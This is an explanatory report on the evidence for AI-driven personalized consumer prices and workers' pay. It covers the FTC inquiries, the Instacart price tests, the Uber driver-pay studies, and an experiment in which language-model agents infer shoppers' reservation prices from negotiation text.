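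The restraint is much weaker for a single delivery or online task. An employer that pays only for finished work does not need the worker to still value the job next month, and each person sees only their own offer. Drivers discuss offers on forums such as UberPeople, but an offer for one trip at one moment is hard to compare with anyone else's. Mechanical Turk and Uber also have the lowest elasticities in the table, so the restraint gives the least protection to the workers whose surplus is the largest share of their pay.

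Fisher notes that platforms can also be reluctant to use their power over one side of a market if doing so harms the other. If low pay drives couriers away, customers wait longer and may leave too. Personalized pay could weaken this reluctance, because a platform could cut pay only for couriers who seem likely to stay.

Employers may also fail to notice the costs of low pay. The warehouse company could have raised pay earlier at little or no net cost, and Emanuel and Harrington stress that wages depend on whether managers believe pay affects productivity. Pay-setting software that learns only from accepted and rejected offers would miss the same costs. It would record the saving on each low offer immediately, but the additional departures would build up over months, in data the software might never use.

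## What has been observed in consumer prices

Firms often publish some results from pricing experiments they run with economists, but they rarely explain how they set everyday prices. Evidence about those prices comes mostly from regulators, lawsuits, journalists and volunteers who take screenshots. As of December 2026, it shows that firms can buy tools for personalizing prices, and that some have shown different people different prices for the same item. None of the best-known cases shows a firm working out the most each customer would pay and charging close to it.

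### What pricing software can do

In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, sent orders for information to eight companies that help others set prices or sort customers. It can issue such orders even when it doesn't suspect a company of breaking the law. Six months later, the FTC (2025) published its staff's first impressions of documents from six of the companies: Mastercard, the consultancies Accenture and McKinsey, and the software firms Revionics, Bloomreach and PROS. The six work with at least 250 clients, including grocery stores, clothing retailers, car rental companies and online casinos.

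Some of the tools need no personal data and recommend prices for a group of stores based on past sales and competitors' prices. Others can record what a shopper does on a website, such as how far she scrolls, how much of a video she watches and whether she sorts products from cheapest to most expensive. A client can add purchase histories, loyalty programs and data from brokers, and link them all to one person through an email address or a browser cookie.

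The tools can change prices, discounts or the order in which products appear. Some update prices every minute, and some made for sales between businesses can produce a quote in milliseconds. The FTC staff describe a hypothetical pharmacy that sends discount codes only to customers who seem to be losing interest. Rankings can make someone pay more even if each product costs the same for everyone. A shop that has identified a customer as a new parent could fill her first page of results with expensive baby thermometers, and she may never see the cheap ones.

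These examples are hypothetical. The FTC staff did not report what any actual customer paid and said their work on how the tools affect prices was still under way. Some of the companies objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices. Revionics had already said that it uses no data about individual consumers (Grantham-Philips, *FTC orders 8 companies to provide information on 'surveillance pricing' practices*). Ferguson had voted for the study but objected to publishing hypothetical cases in place of robust findings (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

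Several of the companies said their tools raised revenue by 2% to 5%. That figure comes partly from marketing, and some of the tools don't use personal data at all. Even so, it is far less than near-perfect discrimination could bring. In the example with five buyers, perfect discrimination raised revenue by 67%.

Ferguson now chairs the FTC, which opened a second inquiry in October 2026, this time into firms that sell directly to the public (FTC, 2026). James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, names them as Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. Each must document the data and tools it uses to set prices within 45 days of receiving its order, so the answers are due around mid-December. The inquiry is not a finding that any of them broke the law.

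### Same groceries, different prices

*Same Cart Different Price* (2025), an investigation of the grocery delivery company Instacart, is the most careful public test of a large seller's prices. Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank that campaigns against personalized pricing, ran it with Consumer Reports and the journalism nonprofit More Perfect Union. In five tests in September 2025, volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, chose the same Safeway or Target store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. Most chose store pickup, so delivery distance could not affect their prices.

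The tests drew 437 participants, but many sent incomplete screenshots or picked the wrong item, so the analysis covers 193 people. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw a box of Wheat Thins at $4.89, 22% saw it at $4.69, 8% at $4.31 and 8% at $3.99.

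Instacart replied that most customers see a standard price, but the screenshots don't show which price that was. If it was $4.89 in Seattle, the people with other prices were getting up to 18% off, and if it was $3.99, almost everyone was paying extra.

Groundwork also estimated that the differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. The 7% is the average variation in the total for a whole cart. At individual stores, the gap between the highest and lowest totals Groundwork lists was about 4% to 8%. So the $1,200 roughly compares a family that always gets the highest prices with one that always gets the lowest. If Instacart reshuffled the groups regularly, most families would pay close to the average.

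Groundwork found that age, race, gender and income did not explain the prices shoppers saw, and neither did how often they had used Instacart, in the tests that recorded it. Shoppers at each store fell into a handful of groups, and everyone in a group saw identical prices. This fits Instacart's explanation that it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal data. The results don't rule out personalization based on something the survey didn't ask about, such as past purchases at a particular store.

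Instacart said only ten retailers were running such tests. Target was apparently not one of them, and told Groundwork that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a markup and had been testing how large the markup should be.

The tests also varied the size of apparent discounts. Every shopper at one Safeway could buy a box of saltines for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, depending on the shopper. A higher crossed-out price may lead people to overestimate what the crackers are worth, which is the kind of mistake Bar-Gill warns about. In that case the seller is trying to raise reservation prices as well as measure them.

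On December 22, 2025, a few weeks after the findings came out, Instacart ended all tests of item prices. It said that two families shopping at the same store at the same time now see the same prices, though retailers can still charge different prices at different stores.

### How random tests can lead to personalized prices

In a random price test, the price doesn't depend on anything about the customer, so the test is not personalized pricing. It does produce the data that personalized pricing needs, as the first ZipRecruiter experiment did. Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) describes the program's purpose as helping retailers learn what kinds of prices customers would pay.

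Suppose a grocer pays $3 for a box of crackers and randomly shows half its shoppers a price of $3.99 and the other half $4.89. It then splits the results by whether the shopper lives near a rival store. Half of all shoppers live near one.

| Shoppers | Share buying at $3.99 | Share buying at $4.89 | Profit per shopper at $3.99 | Profit per shopper at $4.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a rival store | 50% | 20% | $0.50 | $0.38 |
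| Not near one | 50% | 40% | $0.50 | $0.76 |
| Everyone | 50% | 30% | $0.50 | $0.57 |

If the grocer looks only at the bottom row, it charges everyone $4.89. If it uses the first two rows, it charges $3.99 to people near a rival and $4.89 to everyone else, and its average profit rises from 57 to 63 cents. The grocer runs the same test in both cases, but only in the second does it connect the results to facts about each shopper.

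Instacart's tools could already make part of that connection. According to Groundwork, the company told retailers and brands that they could target offers based on whether someone was a new customer, how they shopped in stores and how close they were to a competing store. There is no public evidence that anyone used the results of the price tests to choose those offers.

### Delta's fares

Delta Air Lines uses software from Fetcherr, an AI pricing company, to help set fares. In mid-2025, Delta planned to use it on 20% of its domestic network by the end of the year (Shepardson, *Delta Air assures US lawmakers it will not personalize fares using AI*, 2025). Three senators took this to mean individual pricing. Sen. Mark Warner's office warned that fares would probably rise to each consumer's "pain point", or reservation price (*Warner & Colleagues Demand Answers from Delta on Use of AI*, 2025).

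Delta (2025) replied that this was incorrect. It said it had never used, tested or planned any fare that targets customers with individual prices based on personal data, according to Skift's *Delta Responds to AI-Pricing Backlash*. In a November 2025 letter, the office of Rep. Chuy García (2025) complained that Delta had not answered the senators' substantive questions.

A lawsuit now disputes the denial. *Delta Air Lines Sued Over Alleged AI Surveillance Pricing* (Novak, 2026) reports that eight plaintiffs filed a proposed class action in federal court in Georgia. They allege that Delta passes customers' data to Fetcherr and to Sabre, another technology company, and that the two firms' AI systems determine which fares each person sees. Delta says it has "zero tolerance for discriminatory or predatory pricing". No court has ruled on the claims.

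Delta uses AI in pricing, but it is disputed whether that pricing uses personal data. Nobody has published a test like Groundwork's, in which many people look up the same seat at the same moment and compare fares.

Delta could also use dynamic pricing to take more of passengers' surplus without any personal data. Someone who books two days before departure is more likely to be on a business trip and to accept a high fare than someone who books two months ahead. If software predicts more accurately how many late bookers each flight will attract, the airline can hold back more seats to sell them at a higher price.

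### A television in a parking lot

In 2019, reporters at KARE 11, a Minneapolis television station, looked up a TV in Target's app. The price was $499.99 when they were away from the store and rose to $599.99 when they drove into its parking lot.

Seven district attorneys in California sued Target over the practice in 2022. Hepner told the Senate subcommittee that the higher prices were based on a prediction that shoppers near a Target were unlikely to go to a competitor. That would make economic sense, because someone who has already driven to the store would have to spend more time and fuel to buy the television elsewhere, and so has a worse alternative than someone at home.

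The reporters saw only that the price changed with location. The app may have switched from Target's online price to the store's own price, which may have been higher because stores are expensive to run or because online competition is strong. Everyone in the parking lot could have seen $599.99, so the price may not have depended on who the shopper was. Target settled before any court decided what the app was doing or whether it was legal.

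### Why audits miss personalized prices

To show that a price is personalized, an outside auditor has to rule out every ordinary reason for a price difference. Rent, wages and delivery costs vary by location, and airfares can change within minutes. The House Oversight Committee (2026) told the FTC that rapid price changes make it hard for consumers to recognize personalized prices. Groundwork avoided most of these problems by having all participants look at the same store at the same time.

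Random price tests can also make a small personalized difference hard to detect. Suppose 40 people check the price of Wheat Thins in Seattle, half of them rich and half poor. If prices are random and vary as much as they did there, the two groups' average prices will differ by 17 cents or more about one time in 20. An auditor with 40 shoppers couldn't confidently detect a personalized gap of 10 cents. With all 193 shoppers and the same variation, that 17-cent threshold falls to about 8 cents, or just under 2% of the price. Groundwork's test could probably have detected large differences between demographic groups, but not very small ones.

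Auditors could avoid differences between volunteers by creating new accounts that are identical except for one trait. But new accounts have no purchase history, which is one of the best predictors of what someone would pay. An auditor would have to shop with each account for months to build a history the software could use.

Discounts sent to only some customers are even harder to detect. If a shop lists an item at $20 and emails a 25% coupon to half its customers, the average price paid is $17.50, but auditors who visit the website see $20. They would have to collect emails, app notifications and loyalty offers from many customers to find the discount.

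Insurance is easier to investigate because many regulators require premiums to reflect expected claims. If two drivers are equally risky, a difference between their premiums is hard to explain by cost. Hepner describes a 2015 lawsuit accusing Farmers Insurance of raising premiums for customers whom software had identified as less sensitive to price. The case was settled without a ruling on what the company had done.

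### Inferring who gained from observed prices

Proof of price discrimination would not show whether customers as a group were worse off. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, study what an investigator can conclude from prices and sales alone, without knowing what anyone would have paid or what data the firm had. They assume a single seller that first charges everyone the same price, then divides the same customers into groups and sets the most profitable price for each. In the basic version of the model, an extra unit costs the seller nothing.

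In one of their examples, scaled up to make the numbers easier to read, 1,000 people first buy at $10. The seller then splits its customers into two groups. In one, 700 people buy at $8, and in the other, 400 buy at $12.

The investigator doesn't know how many of the original 1,000 buyers are in each group, but can work out a limit from the seller's choice of price. The high-price group brings in $4,800. If more than 480 people in that group had been willing to pay $10, the seller would have earned more by charging the group $10. So at most 480 of the original buyers are in the high-price group, and at least 520 are in the low-price group, where they save $2 each, or at least $1,040 in total.

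In the other group, the 400 people who still buy pay $2 more each, or $800 in total. Up to 80 others may have stopped buying. By the same reasoning about the seller's best price, they lose at most $75 in total. Consumers as a whole therefore gain at least $165 and, by the paper's best-case formula, at most about $450.

If the high price is $24 instead of $12, and 400 people still pay it, together they lose $5,600. The people in the low-price group gain at most about $1,250, so consumers as a whole lose at least $4,350. Total sales rise from 1,000 to 1,100 whether the high price is $12 or $24, so higher sales don't prove that customers are better off.

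The method can also rule out price discrimination as an explanation. If only 300 people bought at $12, the seller's revenue would fall from $10,000 to $9,200. A seller dividing the same customers into groups to earn more would not have chosen those prices, so something else, such as demand, must have changed.

Groundwork's screenshots don't include the sales figures that the method needs, and random test prices are not the seller's best price for each group. The method would also be difficult to apply to airfares, because demand for a flight keeps changing. It would be more useful to a regulator that can require a firm to hand over sales records from before and after it began to personalize prices. The method measures the change in consumer surplus, so it would not show what share of the possible surplus the firm had captured.

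### Resistance, and what it changes

People disliked this kind of pricing long before AI. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) asked Canadians about a landlord who learns that a tenant has taken a job near the house and is unlikely to move, and who then raises the rent by more than he had planned. Most respondents (91%) called this unfair. But 82% objected to a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels after a storm, although every customer would pay the same. People seem to object to taking advantage of someone's need, whether or not the price is personal.

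Recent polls measure support for new laws. Hepner cites a poll of Colorado voters by his own organization, which campaigns for laws to curb surveillance pricing. About 78% of Republicans, Democrats and independents supported such curbs. Respondents can also tell a pollster that a practice should be illegal without having to give up a convenient shop.

Firms have stopped price tests after bad publicity. In September 2000, customers noticed that Amazon was charging different people different prices for the same DVDs. Amazon said the differences were random and stopped the test. According to press reports at the time, it refunded 6,896 customers an average of $3.10 each. The refunds totaled only about $21,000, so Amazon was presumably more worried about its reputation. Instacart ended its tests 25 years later for a similar reason, although Consumer Reports notes that it also faced a proposed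 federal ban on some individualized pricing and a reported FTC investigation.

Both companies stopped tests that they described as random and that customers could expose by comparing screens. Delta promised not to personalize fares but did not promise to stop using AI to set them. These reversals suggest that resistance works best against price differences people can see.

It has done much less to stop personalized discounts. When Instacart ended its price tests, it said it would keep offering promotions and discounts, including those that brands and retailers pay for. It had told Groundwork that brands may use data on shoppers' behavior to decide who gets a discount. The clothing retailer ASOS has also personalized discount codes, as its trial showed, without a comparable scandal. Customers who pay the full posted price don't feel singled out and may never hear that others got a coupon.

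It isn't clear that firms have moved to coupons because of the backlash, since many were already using them. But a firm under pressure to post one price can still use coupons to personalize what people pay, as long as the posted price is high enough. The seller with five buyers could post a price of $10, send out coupons worth $2, $4, $6 and $8, and collect the full $30.

That strategy could lose customers whom secret personalized prices would keep. The seller would have to raise its posted price from $6, its best uniform price, to $10. A new customer willing to pay only $6 might not get a coupon, because she has no purchase history, and would then leave. Anyone comparing posted prices would also think a rival that charges everyone $6 was much cheaper.

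## What has been observed in workers' pay

Almost all the evidence on personalized pay comes from ride-hailing. A driver may take thousands of jobs from the same company, and each job leaves a record of what the driver was paid. Finding out why two drivers' pay differs is harder, because pay also changes with time, place and demand.

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the legal scholar Veena Dubal describes how firms pay individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using detailed data and formulas that keep changing. Her definition is broader than personalized pay, because it includes pay that varies only with demand or location. It also includes decisions about who gets which job, since a driver who waits longer between trips earns less per hour even if everyone gets the same rate per trip.

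Dubal's evidence comes from several years of fieldwork with on-demand workers who were organizing for better conditions. CBS News recounts her interview with Domingo, an Uber driver who had completed 95 of the 96 trips he needed for a $100 bonus. He waited 45 minutes in a busy part of town for the last one and believed Uber was baiting him to work longer. He may have been right, but when many drivers are chasing bonuses, some will wait a long time for their last trip by chance. To test his suspicion, a researcher would have to compare his wait with those of drivers at the same time and place who had no bonus at stake.

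Michigan Public (2023) describes a test by two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room. They saw nearly identical jobs, but Uber offered one brother slightly more, and they could only guess why. In a reply published by WFDD (2023), Uber said that it pays drivers of electric cars a $1 bonus per ride but "does not personalize fares to individual drivers". It also said that acceptance rates do not affect pay.

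### What Uber's own records show

Uber's UK drivers used to know its take rate, the share of each fare it kept. The rate was 20% at first and later 25%. In early 2023 Uber began introducing dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Both depend on the route, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid, and it forbids drivers from asking them.

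*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) recovered the missing figures using data protection law, which lets people in the UK and the EU demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Through Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that campaigns for gig workers, 258 drivers requested their data and shared records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files for each driver. The files had no trip number linking payments to journeys, so the researchers matched the two by time.

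The table compares average hourly pay in the year before dynamic pricing and the year after. The figures are adjusted for inflation but do not deduct fuel, insurance or other costs. The first row counts all the time a driver was available for work, as a UK employment tribunal did. The second uses Uber's definition, which leaves out the time between jobs.

| Hours counted | Year before | Year after | Change |
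|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives the approximate share of their time that drivers spent on jobs, which fell from 60% to 53%. Longer waits therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay, and lower pay on jobs accounts for the rest. An employer that had learned how little each driver would accept would probably cut pay on jobs. The new system could have caused the longer waits, but so could weaker demand or an influx of new drivers. Drivers who discussed the data with the researchers blamed a recruitment drive. Uber doesn't pay for waiting time, so extra drivers cost it very little.

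Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, although the mean stayed at 25%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

Uber can take more money in total even if the average percentage it takes per fare stays the same. Suppose it takes 25% of a £10 fare and 25% of a £30 fare, which comes to £10. If it switches to 10% of the first and 40% of the second, the average rate is still 25%, but Uber now takes £13. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the records, with Uber keeping a larger percentage of higher fares and drivers earning less per minute on those trips.

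After paying drivers, Uber had £11.70 left for each hour they spent on trips, 38% more than the £8.47 it had left in 2020 to early 2022. The paper mentions no inflation adjustment for this comparison, and UK prices rose sharply between the two periods.

When Uber took a fixed commission, it had to pay the driver more whenever it charged the passenger more. Now it can raise the fare for someone in a hurry and keep the whole increase.

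Most long-standing drivers did worse after the change. Of the 114 with records for the full year on either side of it, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before. Average pay for all 114 fell by 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. (The paper calls this a larger drop than in the full sample, but its own figures show a smaller one.)

Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed at the same time. Their volunteers are also a tiny fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, and people who sign up with a campaign group may be more likely to have had trouble with the company.

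Uber said it did "not recognise the figures", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It also told TaxiPoint, a trade news site, that its UK drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025. That averages about £10,000 each across 100,000 drivers, but calculating their hourly pay would require knowing how many hours they worked.

Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that Worker Info Exchange International filed a case against Uber in Amsterdam in September 2026 for drivers in seven European countries. The group claims that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. Dynamic pricing reached the UK only in 2023, so it cannot explain all of the claimed loss, but the case also covers how Uber allocates work.

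### Does pay depend on the driver?

Pay can fall and become more uneven even if every driver would get the same amount for the same trip. One analysis by Binns and colleagues bears on whether drivers would get the same amount, although they designed it to measure how predictable pay was. They trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 features, such as distance, duration and time of day. A model trained on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023 trips, so what drivers had learned about which trips paid well was of little use. But a model trained on 2023 trips explained 86% of the variation in that year's pay, the same percentage as the 2022 model had explained for 2022.

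If pay had come to depend heavily on who was driving, the features of a trip should have explained less of the variation in pay than before. The analysis cannot rule out smaller differences between drivers, because pay varies mostly with the length of the trip. Suppose pay averages £12 a trip, with a standard deviation of £8, and Uber secretly pays half its drivers 10% above the normal rate and the other half 10% below it. The first group would earn over 20% more than the second for the same work, but this difference would account for only about 3% of the variation in pay.

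Uber's chief executive has described a more personalized system than the company's denial suggests. In a February 2024 call with investors, which Binns and colleagues quote, he said that Uber had moved from flat rates to "point estimates for every single trip based on the driver". He also spoke of targeting trips to drivers according to their preferences and behavior. He may have meant that Uber chooses which trips to show each driver, not that it changes the pay for a given trip.

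Kala, a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Irvine, looks for personalized pay more directly in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, a study of Uber drivers in the US. Uber's switch to algorithmic pay in 2022 did not reach every market at once, so the markets that had not yet switched show what would probably have happened in the others without it. For example, if average pay per trip falls from $12 to $10.80 in a city that has switched and from $12 to $11.70 in one that has not, the estimated effect of switching is the difference between the two falls, or 90 cents. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. Unlike a simple before-and-after comparison, it removes the effect of anything that changes equally in both cities, such as a national rise in fuel prices.

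According to the public summary from April 2026, the switch lowered drivers' average earnings per trip and made pay more personalized. It also shortened drivers' waits between trips and lowered passengers' fares. Earnings per trip fell most for drivers who rejected few offers. Kala has published the direction of these effects but not their size.

Kala interprets the pattern as a sign that Uber uses the offers drivers accept and reject to learn the lowest pay each driver will take, and then tailors its offers to them. If so, drivers have a reason to turn down low offers, as the theory of repeated offers predicts. Uber's statement that acceptance rates do not affect pay would also be wrong, at least for the period Kala studied.

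The same pattern could arise without any personalization. Suppose every trip used to pay $10, and under a new system half the offers pay $6 and half pay $12, at random. Average pay per trip falls to $9 for a driver who accepts every offer and rises to $12 for one who rejects every $6 offer, although both receive the same mix of offers. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to compare the offers drivers receive, including those they reject, for similar trips at the same moment.

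The UK records can be consistent with Kala's result because Binns and colleagues measured pay per hour, while Kala measured it per trip. In the UK records, drivers who earned as much or more after dynamic pricing tended to accept slightly more offers than those who earned less. A driver who accepts three trips an hour at $7 earns $21, while one who holds out for two trips at $9 earns $18. A driver who accepts more offers could therefore be paid less per trip and still earn more per hour.

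### Personalizing who gets the work

A driver who refuses a trip loses more than one fare if the refusal affects which jobs the driver sees next. The San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* reports a survey by two campaign groups, PowerSwitch Action and Gig Workers Rising. Of the drivers who had declined low fares, 73% said that Uber then offered them fewer rides or continued to offer them only low fares. This is weak evidence of punishment, because drivers could have kept getting low fares even if their refusals made no difference. But drivers who suspect a penalty may accept offers they would otherwise refuse. One UK driver told Binns and colleagues that after rejecting two jobs he wondered whether the system was ignoring him, and felt he had better accept the next one even if it didn't suit him.

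A platform in one large Asian city openly allocated work according to drivers' past behavior. Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024), in *Driving the Drivers*, studied its records for December 2018, which covered about 40,000 drivers. The platform had more than 90% of the market and paid everyone by the same schedule, but it gave drivers with higher scores priority for new jobs. It based each driver's score on the hours they had worked over the previous 30 days, with extra points for working at certain times of day. The app showed drivers their scores and how to raise them.

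Drivers who regularly worked at midday or at night earned 8% more per hour than other drivers working at the same time. They received 7% more jobs and spent about 10% less time waiting. Chen, Luo and Yuan checked whether these drivers chose better areas, cancelled unattractive jobs or drove faster, and concluded that none of these explained the gap.

Suppose a driver would work an early morning hour for $5 and a midday hour for $12. The platform must by law pay at least $10 an hour, and in the morning it has more drivers than it needs. If it treats each hour separately, it pays her $10 for the morning and $12 for midday. If it gives morning jobs only to people who also work at midday, she will do both hours for $10 each, because the $5 she gains in the morning outweighs the $2 she loses at midday. The platform saves $2, and her surplus falls from $5 to $3.

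The platform can do this without knowing any individual's reservation wage, as long as it knows that many drivers find midday work less attractive than morning work. Chen, Luo and Yuan point out that a platform able to pay each driver exactly the least they would accept would gain nothing from such a scheme. This platform used one, which suggests that it was some way from perfect wage discrimination, even with more than 90% of the market and detailed records of every trip.

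### Lower earnings without personalization

A platform can also use its market power to lower pay for all drivers alike. Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, estimates that Uber's power over its US drivers lowered their earnings by 15%. The estimate uses public data from around 2017, before Uber introduced algorithmic pay, and a model in which Uber sets one average price and one average commission.

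Fisher inferred how drivers respond to pay from Uber's prices and commission, rather than observing it directly. Assuming Uber had chosen the most profitable prices and commission, he estimated a labor supply elasticity of 4.27, which gives a markdown of 19% in the ordinary monopsony formula. The effect on earnings is different because, on a platform, a change in commission also affects fares and drivers' waiting time.

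If Uber was keeping its commission low in 2017 to attract drivers, the true elasticity would be lower and Uber's market power greater. Caldwell and Oehlsen's experiments, which mostly tested temporary pay changes, implied a markdown of about 50% even for drivers with access to a competitor. A 15% loss is therefore an uncertain baseline, but it does suggest that lower earnings on a platform need not result from personalized pay.

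### Why the studies disagree about fares

The four studies make different comparisons, so they can't all answer the same question. None compares what drivers earn with the least each would have accepted, a comparison needed to calculate the share of surplus captured.

| Study | Main comparison | Separates personalized from dynamic pay? | Result for drivers | Passengers' fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
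| Binns and colleagues | UK drivers before and after dynamic pricing | No | 14% less per hour | Higher afterwards |
| Kala | Markets that switched at different times | Partly, through drivers' rejection rates | Less per trip | Lower because of the switch |
| Chen, Luo and Yuan | Drivers working in the same hour, and a model without priority | Yes, for allocation of work | 8% more per hour for favored drivers | Lower with priority than without |
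| Fisher | Uber's choices and a model without its power over drivers | No, pay is not personalized | 15% lower earnings | No lower |

Kala's study and the study from Asia come closest to isolating personalized pay. In the Asian city, the rate was the same for everyone, so the earnings gap between drivers came from how work was allocated. But Kala's summary describes differences in the pay itself.

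A large earnings gap between groups of drivers does not prove that a platform treats them differently. Chen, Luo and Yuan cite earlier research on Uber in the US that traced the whole gap between men's and women's earnings to experience, driving speed and where drivers chose to work.

The UK and US studies of algorithmic pay disagree most about fares. In the UK, Binns and colleagues found that passengers paid more after Uber introduced its new system, but they had no comparison group, so some of the increase may have come from inflation or stronger demand. Kala's US study compared markets that had switched with markets that had not, which is a better way to measure the effect on fares. This difference in method could also explain why drivers waited longer in the UK study but less in the US one. Uber may also have used the system differently in the two countries.

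The study from Asia suggests how personalization could make rides cheaper. Giving favored drivers priority brings more of them onto the road when drivers are scarce. Chen, Luo and Yuan estimate that if the platform had to assign jobs at random, it would raise fares by an average of 7.8% to deal with the shortage. Passengers' surplus and the platform's revenue would each fall by 1.4%, while drivers' surplus would rise by 0.5%. Drivers who switched to more flexible hours would gain the most.

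Fisher explains why passengers may not benefit when a platform simply pays drivers less. Lower fares would attract more passengers, but lower pay would attract fewer drivers, so passengers would wait longer and some would leave. In his model, the platform profits most by keeping fares the same and taking a higher commission.

When drivers' pay falls, the change in fares determines who gets the money they lose. Suppose a passenger pays $16 for a trip and the driver gets $12. If algorithmic pay lowers the driver's earnings to $10.80 and the fare to $15, the driver loses $1.20, of which $1 goes to the passenger and only 20 cents to the platform. If the fare stays at $16, the platform keeps the full $1.20. The driver loses the same amount in both cases, but only the second brings the platform much closer to taking all the surplus.

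### Has the practice spread beyond platforms?

Outside ride-hailing and delivery, there is more evidence of software that could personalize pay than of employers who personalize it. In *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, a 2025 brief from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, Dubal and Negrón review 500 companies that sell AI tools for managing workers. They consider the products of 20 of these companies highly likely to produce what they call surveillance pay.

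Of these 20 vendors, five specialize in customer service, four in health care, one in delivery and one in manufacturing, while the other nine sell to several industries. Products from 16 of them connect directly to payroll or personnel systems. Most give workers no way to see the data or reasoning behind a pay decision. The brief names Intuit, Salesforce, Colgate-Palmolive and Freddie Mac among the employers that use such tools.

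A customer may buy one of these products to schedule shifts or review calls and never connect it to pay. For one group of vendors, whose products have no link to pay systems based on performance scores, the researchers write that they "suspect" customers use the results when deciding on pay. The brief's review did not include payroll records, so it shows what employers could buy but not how many use these products to set wages.

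Many of the tools also measure performance, which is different from estimating the lowest pay a worker would accept. A call center that pays a bonus for satisfied customers is rewarding performance, as employers have long done with commissions. Pay is personalized if two agents get the same results but one receives a smaller bonus because software predicts she won't leave. The brief's definition of surveillance pay covers both practices.

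Dubal reports that Amazon pays bonuses to the small firms that deliver its parcels, based partly on scores from AI cameras in their vans. The cameras wrongly penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers missed bonuses as a result. Such mistakes can reduce workers' pay, but they don't show that Amazon estimates how little each driver would accept.

Nursing apps may come closer to paying each worker the least they would accept. *Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages* (Dubal and Teachout, 2025) cites a report by the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, which found that some nurses earn different amounts because an algorithm manipulates how they bid against each other for work. Dubal and Teachout want states to ban the practice but concede that its prevalence is hard to measure. Several of their most striking examples are hypothetical, such as an employer that pays a worker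 less because she took out a payday loan.

Bidding can reveal workers' reservation wages, the least they would accept, without any personal data. Suppose three nurses would work a shift for $30, $34 and $40 an hour, and an app gives it to the lowest bidder. If all of them can see the bids, the second nurse drops out at $34, so the first gets the shift for just under that, almost $4 more than her minimum. Her pay depends on the second nurse's minimum rather than her own. If the app hides the other bids or makes the competition look stronger than it is, she may bid lower than she needs to.

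Salaried employees in the UK and the EU could use the same legal right as Uber's drivers to find out whether their employer does something similar. They would have much less data, since a driver's file may contain thousands of payments for comparable trips, while an employee might get one raise a year. They would have to pool the records of many colleagues with similar jobs and performance, then check whether those the software rated unlikely to leave got smaller raises.

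## How well AI can infer what a person would pay or accept

ZipRecruiter's pricing model used answers on a form, and those answers explained only part of what a business would pay. A language model can also use what people write in their own words, such as why they want a product, what they already own and how they react to a price. Researchers have found that models are much better at learning about artificial shoppers from such text than at predicting the choices of real people.

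### Reading a budget from a conversation

In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one AI agent shop for wireless headphones and another sell them. The buying agent's instructions described one of six consumers, who ranged from a graduate student on a tight budget to an audiophile who had spent thousands of dollars on home equipment. The researchers assigned each consumer a reservation price (the most they would pay) between $50 and $500, but the instructions gave no dollar amount. The agents discussed five products, priced from $49.99 to $399.99, for up to four rounds. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the consumer's reservation price.

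For comparison, some buyers received only a dollar budget and instructions to keep it secret. Alavi and Nozari ran 360 conversations with profiles and 360 with secret budgets. The table shows the average estimates.

| Assigned reservation price | Profile | Profile, identifying phrases removed | Profile, dollar amounts removed | Secret budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $161 | $111 |
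| $100 | $104 | $112 | $211 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $310 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $440 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $775 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $1,390 | $222 |

The estimate rose by an average of $1.00 for each extra dollar in the assigned price with profiles, but by only $0.21 with secret budgets. An agent that knew the exact limit and was told to hide it revealed less than an agent that knew only what sort of person it was shopping for.

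The buyers often mentioned that they were students or consultants, so the estimates might have rested on stereotypes about those groups. To check, Alavi and Nozari had a model delete occupations, hobbies, possessions and remarks about money from the conversations, but keep the questions about features, the reactions to prices and the final choices. The slope was still 0.93. A shopper can reveal a tight budget just by repeatedly asking whether a better pair is worth another $40.

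The seller's quoted prices mattered more. Without any dollar amounts or common budget phrases, the estimates still ranked the six consumers correctly, but the average error rose from $48 to $331.

Even a $48 error is large for some buyers. The estimates for the student assigned a price of $50 were off by $38 on average and nearly always too high, so a seller who charged the estimated price would usually lose the sale. The average estimate was above the assigned price at all six price levels. A seller could lower the estimates to correct for this, but it would need real sales to find out by how much.

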